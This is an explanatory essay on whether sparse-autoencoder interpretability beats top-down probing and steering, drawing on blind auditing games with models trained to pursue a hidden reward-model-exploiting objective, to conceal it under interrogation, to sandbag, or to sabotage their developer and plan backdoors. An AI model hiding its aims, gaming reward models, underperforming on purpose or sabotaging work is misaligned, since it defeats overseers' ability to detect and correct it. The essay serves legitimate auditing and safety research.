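# Does bottom-up interpretability find what top-down methods miss?

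## The two approaches and what would count as finding something the other missed

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers design the training of such a system. The training then produces billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read off as rules. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned have two broad ways in. Bottom-up interpretability, also known as mechanistic interpretability, takes the network apart into small pieces and tries to work out what each piece does. Top-down interpretability starts from a concept that a person has named, such as honesty, and looks for whatever inside the network tracks it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the contrast neatly: one approach identifies the roles of network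 components, the other identifies components for given roles. (Usage varies. They count both as mechanistic interpretability, while the top-down school keeps that name for its rivals.)

Developers can test for flaws they foresaw. Defenders of bottom-up work claim that only their methods can find the flaws nobody foresaw, which is why the debate matters for safety. Judging this claim requires some familiarity with the tools and some agreement beforehand on what would count as success.

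### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which later layers take as input. In a large model, this list has thousands of entries. A white-box method reads or changes the model's activations or weights. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

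Each entry in the list belongs to one neuron, and early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but most neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Both camps therefore work with directions that run across many neurons. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and its strength to how far the activation extends along that direction. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, in which every concept works this way, is false for some models. The weaker version, in which some concepts do, has a good deal of support. Here, a feature means a direction that responds to a recognisable concept.

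### Starting from a named concept

The simplest top-down recipe is the difference in means. A researcher collects texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and subtracts one average activation *h* from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

Suppose activations had only three entries. Two honest statements give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two dishonest statements give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), with mean (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the dishonest mean from the honest mean gives v = (2, −1, 0). To score a new activation, the researcher takes its dot product with v, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The honest mean scores 5 and the dishonest mean scores 0, so the midpoint, 2.5, is a natural cut-off. An activation of (3, 0, 5) scores 6 and is classified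 as honest, while (0, 2, 5) scores −2 and is classified as dishonest.

Researchers can also use the same vector to change the model's activations. Adding v to (0, 2, 5) gives (2, 1, 5), which scores 3 and is now on the other side of the line. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. A probe reads activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train on labeled activations.

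Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used a similar method in *Representation Engineering*, the founding paper of the top-down school. They prompted a model to consider how much of a concept each text contained, recorded the activation at the last token, took differences between pairs of activations, and kept the direction along which those differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough, and most of the procedure needed no labels. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the answers of Llama-2 chat models scored 32% on average. Reading a truthfulness direction from the same models' activations scored between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. This result compares using a model's internals with using its outputs alone, and it doesn't include a bottom-up method. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language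 Models* (2025), a survey of later work that built on this paper, divides the practice into the same two steps, reading a representation and then using it for control.

### Taking activations apart without names

The main bottom-up tool of recent years is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training data carry no labels. In the plainest form, which *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) sets out, an encoder turns the activation *h* into feature strengths *f*, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation ĥ:

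$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The weights W and offsets b come from training, which minimises the squared error between ĥ and h plus a penalty λ times the sum of the feature strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The dictionary may have far more features than the activation has entries, but the penalty pushes the network to describe each activation with only a few of them.

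A small example has activations with two entries and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the columns of W_d. The rows of W_e are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), b_e is (0, 0, −2), and b_d is zero. The activation (2, 2) gives W_e h + b_e = (0, 0, 2), so f = (0, 0, 2) and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2), a perfect copy from one active feature. The code (2, 2, 0) would give the same copy at twice the penalty. The activation (2, 0) is also copied perfectly from one feature, with f = (2, 0, 0). But (3, 3) gives f = (0, 0, 4), which decodes to (4, 4). Real SAEs also make sizable errors. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's true activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

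Three features fit into two dimensions here because they are rarely active together. Under the superposition hypothesis, real networks pack in concepts the same way. This hypothesis is the main reason to prefer SAEs to older methods that can't find more directions than the space has dimensions.

Training does not label the features, so someone, usually another language model, has to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common. For example, one feature is active on mentions of Constantinople and of the Eastern Roman Empire in English, French and Spanish, and is labeled "Byzantine Empire". Researchers can then map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt, which produces an attribution graph.

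### Tools that fit neither camp

The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the matrix that the model normally uses at the end to turn activations into token predictions. The result is a ranking of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped computing at that point. The method resembles bottom-up work because researchers don't choose a concept beforehand, but it doesn't decompose the activation, and it can describe it only in terms of the model's tokens.

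Activation explainers are harder to place. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. At a placeholder position in the question, where the oracle's own activation is h, they add the foreign activation v rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

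The training combines about a million examples of answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activation. Much of this is supervised learning on concepts that people chose. But an investigator can ask an open question, such as what the model's goal is, and get an answer that nobody listed in advance. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. The answer would then give the investigator no information that wasn't already in the transcript.

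We credit discoveries made with a logit lens or an activation explainer to white-box access, not to the bottom-up or top-down approach. If either tool matches an SAE on the same case, the SAE's decomposition was not necessary for the discovery.

### The case for working from the top

Zou and colleagues borrowed their argument from neuroscience. One tradition, which they trace to Sherrington, explains thought by connections between individual neurons; another, the Hopfieldian view, explains it by patterns across whole populations of neurons. They judged that the first had explained simple mechanisms well but complex ones poorly, and expected the same in neural networks. Finding circuits took a lot of manual work. Some networks also keep functioning after researchers delete entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they depend on precise machinery. In a later talk, *Improving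 AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) offered the ideal gas law as a model, because it predicts a gas's behaviour from pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. Zou and colleagues still called for both bottom-up and top-down research in the appendix to their 2023 paper.

Hendrycks, the last-named author of that paper, was less conciliatory two years later, when he and Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in AI Frontiers (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking individual molecules. If an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, could capture terabytes of weights, they reason, the model itself could have been far smaller. They add that such a condensed explanation would leave out the many rare, odd cases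 where danger tends to lie.

They also list disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT showed a clear pattern on one dataset and a different one on another. A months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla found a group of neurons that only partly explained how the model did a task, and explained it less well when the task's format changed. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind made them a lower priority. They say the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should work with representations instead.

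The compression argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model. It is weaker against a partial search, since an auditor can check whether a model has a hidden aim without explaining everything else it does. The argument also applies to top-down methods, because a single honesty direction is a more drastic summary than a dictionary of millions of features. The complaint about neurons is now dated, as an SAE feature is a pattern across a population of neurons, just as a reading vector is. The two schools now differ in how they find their directions, and in particular in whether somebody has to think of the concept first.

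### The reply, and its limits

The case for bottom-up methods is that nobody can build a probe for a concept they have not thought of, because building one requires examples of that concept. Sharkey and colleagues write that probing can only find "concepts that we were already looking for".

In *Position*, a paper devoted to this defence, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) sort the evidence on SAEs by whether the experimenter supplied the concept or used the SAE to find it. In the comparisons that SAEs lost, such as detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or making a chatbot mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the experimenter supplied the concept. They find these losses unsurprising because an SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the activation it copies, so a classifier on the original has at least as much to work with. In the successes, the task was to find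 the concept. They count a familiar concept as "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know that it matters to the question being studied. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click.

The distinction is sound. Probes cannot discover a concept nobody named, but this does not show that SAEs can. The features an SAE learns depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general web text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat had one. Labelling features also reintroduces human expectations, and people can find plausible explanations for directions picked at random.

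A top-down search is not limited to concepts the researcher thinks of, because a language model can propose a thousand concepts and write the examples for each. The search can also reveal an unexpected fact about a familiar concept. Zou and colleagues built directions for six basic emotions in a Llama-2 chat model that refused all of a set of harmful requests. Adding the sadness direction had no effect, but adding the happiness direction made the model comply with every request. They had chosen happiness in advance, but its effect on refusals surprised them.

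*SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post responding to Hendrycks and Hiscott, questions whether researchers need to choose between the two methods, since both could be useful. One commenter still wanted an unsupervised method that finds all of a model's features. The commenter also wanted SAEs compared with strong baselines on specific problems, and of the two requests, this is the one that evidence can settle.

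### Four tests

The statement that bottom-up work found what another method missed combines several claims, and a study can support one without supporting the rest. Readers can tell these claims apart by asking four questions.

1. *Surprise.* Was the finding unanticipated?
2. *Confirmation.* Did an intervention, or a known ground truth, bear it out?
3. *Comparison.* Did a comparator with equal access and equal effort fail to find it?
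4. *Consequence.* Did it change what the investigators concluded?

Whether a finding is a surprise depends on what was found, not on the tool used. Someone who searches SAE feature labels for "deception" is using a bottom-up tool to run a top-down search, because they chose the concept before they looked.

Findings need confirmation because, as Sharkey and colleagues complain, the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Zou and colleagues provide a useful series of four tests. Correlation shows that a direction goes along with a concept. Strengthening or suppressing the direction shows that it has effects. Removing it shows whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring it after removal shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Alternatively, researchers can deliberately train a model to have a known flaw, creating a "model organism". In an "auditing game", investigators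 who have not been told the flaw try to find it. The best-known auditing game, from 2025, is the case that defenders of SAEs cite most.

Studies skip comparison more often than any other test. When a study has no comparator, the verdict has to be "untested" rather than "failed". Weak comparators also mislead. In the TruthfulQA experiment above, asking the Llama models to rate how truthful each answer was raised the output-only score from 32% to 47%, a gain equal to about half the apparent advantage of looking inside the models. Effort is hard to equalise even when researchers try to be fair. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each of their oracle's tasks and kept the better one, while the rival methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps, but the oracle for the largest open model had first taken 90 hours of training on high-end chips.

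A tool can pass all of these and still make no difference to an investigation. In *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI investigator different tools and measured how often it named the behaviour. A tool's uplift is how much more often the investigator succeeds with the tool than without it. Some tools produced relevant evidence but little uplift, because the investigator neglected them, could not tell signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A tool may also help only with hypothesis generation (proposing what might explain a behaviour) or only with discrimination (telling which proposal is right). Once someone has named the concept, a probe or a plain prompt may discriminate as well as an SAE.

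Two of the cases above meet some of the tests but not all. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier headline study of their own, which used SAE features of text to propose what makes people click. The proposals were unanticipated, could be checked against click data, and beat those from topic models and from prompting a language model. But the study discovered facts about headlines, not about a network's hidden workings. Zou and colleagues' happiness result was surprising and was confirmed by manipulation. Nobody ran an SAE on the same model to see whether it would have led to the same result, so it is also untested whether the top-down method found something that bottom-up work would miss.

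### Three comparators

"The other methods" can mean three different things, and a win over one of them carries no guarantee about the next.

Black-box methods come first because they take little effort and need no special access. An investigator can force the opening words of a reply, have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, or drop the chat format and let it continue raw text. A second model can generate dozens of such attempts. If an SAE outperforms all of these methods, the result shows that using the model's internals helped, but not that decomposing the network did, since a probe or a steering vector also uses the internals. Many studies only compare methods that have access to the internals with methods that don't. Sheshadri and colleagues group steering vectors, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles into one white-box category. This suits their purpose,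 but comparing bottom-up with top-down methods requires separate results for each tool rather than an average over the category.

The dispute is therefore about how bottom-up methods compare with top-down white-box methods. A fair comparison gives the top-down methods the same model, the same number of hours and no hint of the answer, and lets the investigator try many concepts. A method that beats them may still not outperform black-box methods. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle did better than every earlier white-box tool on three tests in which a model keeps a secret, but it matched or beat the best black-box method on only two of them.

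The remaining method to compare against is a search of the training data. Someone who holds the data can read it, run keyword searches, or use influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples shaped a result. This can be very effective for planted flaws. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it outright, 40,000 per behaviour, and a few minutes' reading would presumably reveal it. A developer can search its own model's training data, so an SAE that beats every method available to an outsider with only the weights may still be a poor choice for the developer. Data searches can also miss things, however. In one of the secret-keeping tests, the model learns to give hints towards a word that appears nowhere in its training data. No keyword search would find that word, though a person who read the hints might well guess it.

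## A blind audit of a model with a planted objective

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. Supporters of bottom-up interpretability often cite this auditing game because some of the successful teams had SAEs. However, one successful team had no SAE, and the SAEs were trained on the same documents used to teach the model its objective.

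### The secret

Developers often finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have this flaw. Its objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even when this made the answer worse for the user.

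*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which audits the same model again, describes how it was made. The model started as Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its extra training text included invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that catalogued 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to hide that it was doing so.

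The other five biases served as a test, because a model pursuing a high score would show them, while one that had only learned 47 habits would not be expected to. According to a reader's notes on the original paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model did exploit the five. It also followed new biases that it encountered only in its prompt, and did so more when the prompt attributed them to reward models. A team that noticed chocolate in the omelette had therefore found only a symptom of the model's objective, and had to identify the objective itself to win.

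### What each team could use

According to the same notes, only teams 1 and 2 could use SAEs. Team 4 could query the model but had neither its weights nor its training data. The notes list no such restriction for team 3, so it presumably had both.

| Team | SAE | Weights | Training data | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
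| 4 | No | No | No | No |

Team 4 lacked three things, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered. Team 3 won without an SAE, so the SAE was not necessary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, says that success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data" and that the team without data failed.

The game produced four results, each from a team with different skills, and nobody can rerun it with the same people because they now know the answer. SAEs may well have helped Teams 1 and 2, but both teams also had the training data, so the game didn't test whether an SAE could find the objective on its own. It compared different combinations of access rather than SAEs against top-down tools, and all the combinations that succeeded included the data.

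### What the SAE had already seen

The SAE in the original game was trained on text that included the invented documents, so it could learn a feature for reward-model biases. The texts that activate such a feature most strongly would be the documents themselves, and an auditor who looked up the feature would find the answer in them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may work here as a complicated form of "semantic search", which finds passages similar in meaning to a query.

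Training an SAE on the data was fair, since a developer auditing its own model could do the same. But the developer could also run an ordinary semantic search on the data without training an SAE. Marks drew a similar conclusion in a forum exchange about SAEs, writing that semantic search had been a good baseline in the game and that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised.

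He argued that the lesson from a simple baseline doing well depends on the baseline. If a linear probe matches an SAE, the credit mostly moves from SAEs to another way of reading internals, whereas if a text search matches an SAE, interpretability as a whole had less to offer on the task. He put the auditing game almost entirely in the second category. He also estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated, even though his game is the usual example of that use.

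The model's outputs also revealed information about its objective. The model was trained to conceal the objective in conversations where it played the assistant, but it can also generate text outside that role. One method has it write the user's next message. Another has it continue a third-person passage that describes an assistant with strange habits and breaks off just before giving their root cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, whose replication the next part covers, report that in the original model the user-message method revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the third-person method in 11.4%.

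These rates are low, but repeated sampling would probably produce a leak. At 11.4%, twenty independent samples would include at least one about 91% of the time. At 1.2%, a hundred samples would include one about 70% of the time. An auditor would still have to notice the odd sample and take it seriously, and team 4, which had only the model's outputs, did not find the objective. So the information was available to a black-box method, but an auditor using one might still have missed the objective.

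### The replication on an open model

Haiku 3.5's weights are not public, so outsiders could not check any of this. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights are public (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They followed the same three stages, with some changes. Sheshadri is also the first author of AuditBench.

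1. *Mid-training.* They trained Llama on the original invented documents, as plain text and not as chat, to imitate further pretraining.
2. *Preference training.* They replaced the original mix of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each prompt they sampled six answers, four of them with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. One point went to every bias that a classifier judged both applicable and applied, so an answer with openings for three biases that used two of them scored 2. They then paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.
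3. *Adversarial training.* Claude devised conversations to make the model confess. The researchers sampled some replies with instructions to hide the objective and some without, and used DPO again to favour the replies that hid it.

They held five biases out of the preference training, as in the original, and the finished model exploited them more than the mid-trained one had. Plain fine-tuning on high-scoring answers instead made the model exploit them less than before. DPO therefore appears to have taught the model something broader than the specific biases it was trained on. But the replica did poorly on another test, in which news articles in the prompt described a new bias and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else. The preference for reward models grew by 11 percentage points over training in Haiku, but the increase in Llama was small, and the confidence intervals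 largely overlapped. Llama may therefore have less of a single hidden aim for an auditor to find.

The concealment, however, worked better than in the original. The researchers ran their automated interrogation 100 times at each stage. Before adversarial training, it often got the model to reveal the objective. After the training, it almost never did, even when the interrogator had been told the objective or could write the opening words of the model's reply. For example, when a user asked why an answer gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, the model before the training attributed this to biases in reward models and cited an Oxford study. After the training, it called the format a helpful way to express probabilities.

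This interrogation method had also supplied the training examples, so some resistance was to be expected. The two ways of sampling outside the assistant role were a fairer test because the adversarial training had not used them. Both revealed the objective before that training and essentially failed after it. Each got only 100 samples, and at the weaker method's leak rate of 1.2%, that many samples would contain no leaks about 30% of the time. A rate of 11.4% would produce about 11 leaks, so the third-person method does seem to work less well on Llama than it did on Haiku.

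### Feature 30277

After exhausting their black-box attempts, Sheshadri and colleagues turned to an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on ordinary chat with the unmodified Llama, so its training data did not include the invented documents. For each feature, they summed its activation at the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in their preference data, then inspected the 20 features with the highest totals.

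One of them, feature 30277, was active when the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending a film, urging the user to vote, or forcing an answer into a compare-and-contrast list. These behaviours have nothing obvious in common. The feature was also active where the invented documents mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases. The researchers take this to suggest that the model had linked the behaviours to what it had read about reward models.

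The feature was also polysemantic, meaning it responded to several unrelated things. In the original Llama, it was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who looked it up in the usual way would have found many chemistry examples. The researchers' summary calls it "related to reinforcement learning", which is a loose description given those examples.

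A blind auditor would also have had less information than the researchers, who knew the objective, had prompts on which the model exploited its biases, and could check the feature against the invented documents. They ran no auditing game on the replica and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a separate game in which a team looked for models that deliberately underperform. The investigators tried SAEs only after the game had ended, and they warn that when people already know which models are underperforming, their success with a technique is not strong evidence that it would have succeeded in a blind game.

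Still, the feature could have helped an auditor who had noticed the needless decimals and the film recommendations separately, by suggesting that they might share a cause. It doesn't identify that cause, and the researchers report no intervention on the feature to confirm the hypothesis. The auditor could also have tried a top-down method, taking the difference in means between answers with needless decimals and ordinary ones, then checking whether the resulting direction also responds to the film recommendations. This approach is untested.

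*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tried another white-box method on the Llama replica. An introspection adapter is a set of additional weights trained to make a model describe its own learned behaviours. Asked 100 generic questions, the adapted model described 16 of its 52 behaviours, including one that it had generalised to without direct training. Its answers never mentioned that it was optimising for a reward model's score, so the method again found symptoms without finding their cause. The method is neither bottom-up nor top-down, and it was not tested alongside an SAE or a probe.

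### Automated auditors

Unlike a person, an AI auditor can play the same blind game repeatedly, starting afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Bricken and colleagues ran an investigator agent through the original game many times. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time, and its main weakness was fixing on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one win about 43% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain the gain.

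Bricken and colleagues concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search were both "key" to winning. In one of their examples, the agent used an SAE to form a hypothesis about a symptom, that the model recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it in conversation. The researchers acknowledge that their results may be unrepresentative because they developed the agent on the same game they tested it on.

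The most informative experiment changed only the SAE. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues' agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the documents about the Oxford study. Both arms used the same bottom-up method, so the result doesn't compare SAEs with probes, but it does show that the clue depended on the SAE having been trained on the planted text.

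An agent could also find the planted documents without an SAE. Anthropic released the transcript of a run in which the agent had only conversation tools and two ways of searching the data, by keyword and by meaning. The agent noticed odd habits over more than a hundred turns of conversation, and a search for them at turn 126 returned over 175 matches and led it to the fictional study. A semantic search at turn 606 returned documents describing at least 25 further behaviours. In its final report, the agent attributed the behaviours to fabricated training content across many fields, not to the pursuit of a reward model's score. The report also lists more than 139 behaviours, but Marks and colleagues had planted knowledge of only 52, so many entries must be duplicates, side effects or mistakes.

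### A second attempt without the planted text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Haiku model with a new agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that had no information about the original game. They wanted to see whether any tool could find the objective without exposure to the training data. One candidate was an SAE trained on generic text. The other was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), an activation explainer made of two language models. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

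The SAE did not reliably help in any set-up. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause without any training data. In a typical successful run, it first got the model to show one of its habits, then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations, which labelled the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA did not help the agent find many more habits.

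Some features of the experiment favoured the NLA. It began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so some of its descriptions may reflect what it learned from those documents as much as the activation it was describing. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias, a hint that a blind auditor would not have had. An NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. However, the SAE was given the same layer and the same generic text, so the comparison was reasonably fair on those points, and the SAE did worse. As with other activation explainers, the NLA's success is evidence for the value of white-box access, but it doesn't favour either bottom-up or top-down methods.

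Searching the data was again hard to beat. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often typed "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The NLA didn't help these agents and may have distracted them. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to be in the later stages and searched mostly there.

The agents in those searches named the concept themselves, so the need to name a concept first would not have ruled out a top-down method. An auditor who can search for "reward model" can also write examples about reward models, build a direction from them, and check whether it is active when the chocolate appears. None of these studies of the planted objective reports an auditor trying this, so they don't show that the top-down approach fails on the best-known case for bottom-up discovery.

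### Overt saboteurs

Bricken and colleagues had also built an agent that did not use the model's internals. It held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and flagged the suspicious ones for a person to review. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the three it missed included two of the more dangerous ones, deliberately underperforming on research and writing code only to pass tests.

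Anthropic uses an auditing agent of this type before it releases a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested it blind on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. The other two were benign. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

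The agent's summary and average scores flagged only one of the three. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, and the scores for individual transcripts almost always reflected it, but it was not visible in the averages because even the benign models behaved erratically fairly often. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had marked as bizarre. In one, a model refused an order to deploy another AI system without authorisation, but its written reasoning referred to its "actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic.

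The decisive clue therefore came from a person reading a model's outputs. The audit was entirely black-box. It compared an agent alone with an agent plus a human, so it doesn't show whether an SAE or a probe would have done better or worse. The result also doesn't carry over to the 2025 model, which had been trained to conceal its aim. Treutlein and colleagues expect saboteurs to be much harder to catch when their bad work looks like honest error, because no single transcript would be incriminating.

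When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside the assistant role, one of the three models continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Bowman had not come across this during the game, even though the audit involved an overt saboteur. The same kind of sampling had made the 2025 model leak its secret.

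## Audits repeated by AI agents across many planted behaviours

The 2025 auditing game had only one secret, and a tool that finds it may not find others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the blind audit on 56 models, changing only the tool they gave their AI investigator. They compare each tool with plain conversation rather than comparing bottom-up with top-down methods. Their white-box group contains both kinds of method, so we can regroup the results to compare them.

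### The models and the investigator

Every model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only praise but responds normally to everyone else, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy.

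The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. Before any models were trained to conceal their behaviour, the document-trained models admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for the transcript-trained models, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 announcement of the benchmark.

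There were also two kinds of concealment training. An automated interrogator drew out confessions, and another model rewrote those replies to remove the incriminating parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), it also learned to avoid the original confessions, and it then confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

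The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most conditions it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and a second model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each tool was used in 896 audits. The scoring is generous because an agent got full credit for one correct guess out of ten, while a real auditor who raised nine false alarms would soon lose the developer's attention.

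The success rates below are corrected figures. In the first published version, about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the KTO models learned to invent replies from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained those models and reran everything.

They released a second set of models built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and results from these need more caution. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did, but only 7 passed. An audit that finds nothing in one of the other six may have failed because there was little to find.

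### Prompts in bulk

With conversation alone, the agent found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time, but it reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding.

The black-box methods described earlier (forced openings, user messages and raw text continuation) did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts (34.5% to 35.0% success). Sheshadri and colleagues then built "scaffolded" versions, in which a second copy of Haiku wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. With the same access as before, making many more attempts raised success to 58.0% for raw text, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for forced openings, the three best results of the study.

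Most of the gain came from document-trained models, where scaffolded text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of audits after supervised concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. This is unsurprising, because the tool prompts a model to continue documents, and these models had learned their behaviour from documents. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. So the 58.0% depends heavily on how the researchers trained the models, and nobody knows which training method most resembles how a real flaw would arise.

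### The white-box tools by camp

Average success across five white-box tools rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest class, the document-trained models with supervised concealment training. It stayed within a point of the baseline on transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, and fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points on KTO models. But these averages combine tools that have little in common.

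| Tool | Camp | What the agent received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Bottom-up | Labels of features active on 50 fixed prompts | Little benefit on any class of model |
| Honesty steering | Top-down | A normal and a steered reply to each message | 22.3% overall, against 35.5% with conversation alone |
| Prefill steering | Top-down | A normal and a steered reply to each message | One of the two strongest; beat conversation on 8 of 14 behaviours |
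| Activation oracle | Neither | Descriptions of activations on the same 50 prompts | One of the two strongest; beat conversation on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Logit lens | Neither | Mid-network token predictions on the same 50 prompts | Little benefit on any class of model |

The five methods performed unevenly on the easiest class. Honesty steering scored about 29%, 11 points below conversation. The average across all five was 46.9%, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. If the SAE and the logit lens stayed near the baseline of 40%, the oracle and prefill steering must have averaged around 60%.

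One of the best white-box tools and the worst one were therefore both top-down. Both use steering vectors computed by the same subtraction at the same layer, but from different examples. For honesty, the researchers subtracted the activation on one dishonest reply from the activation on one honest reply, which is fewer examples than Zou and colleagues had usually needed. For prefill steering, they used a handful of questions and compared replies that opened with the start of a confession with replies that opened blandly ("I'd be happy to help with that").

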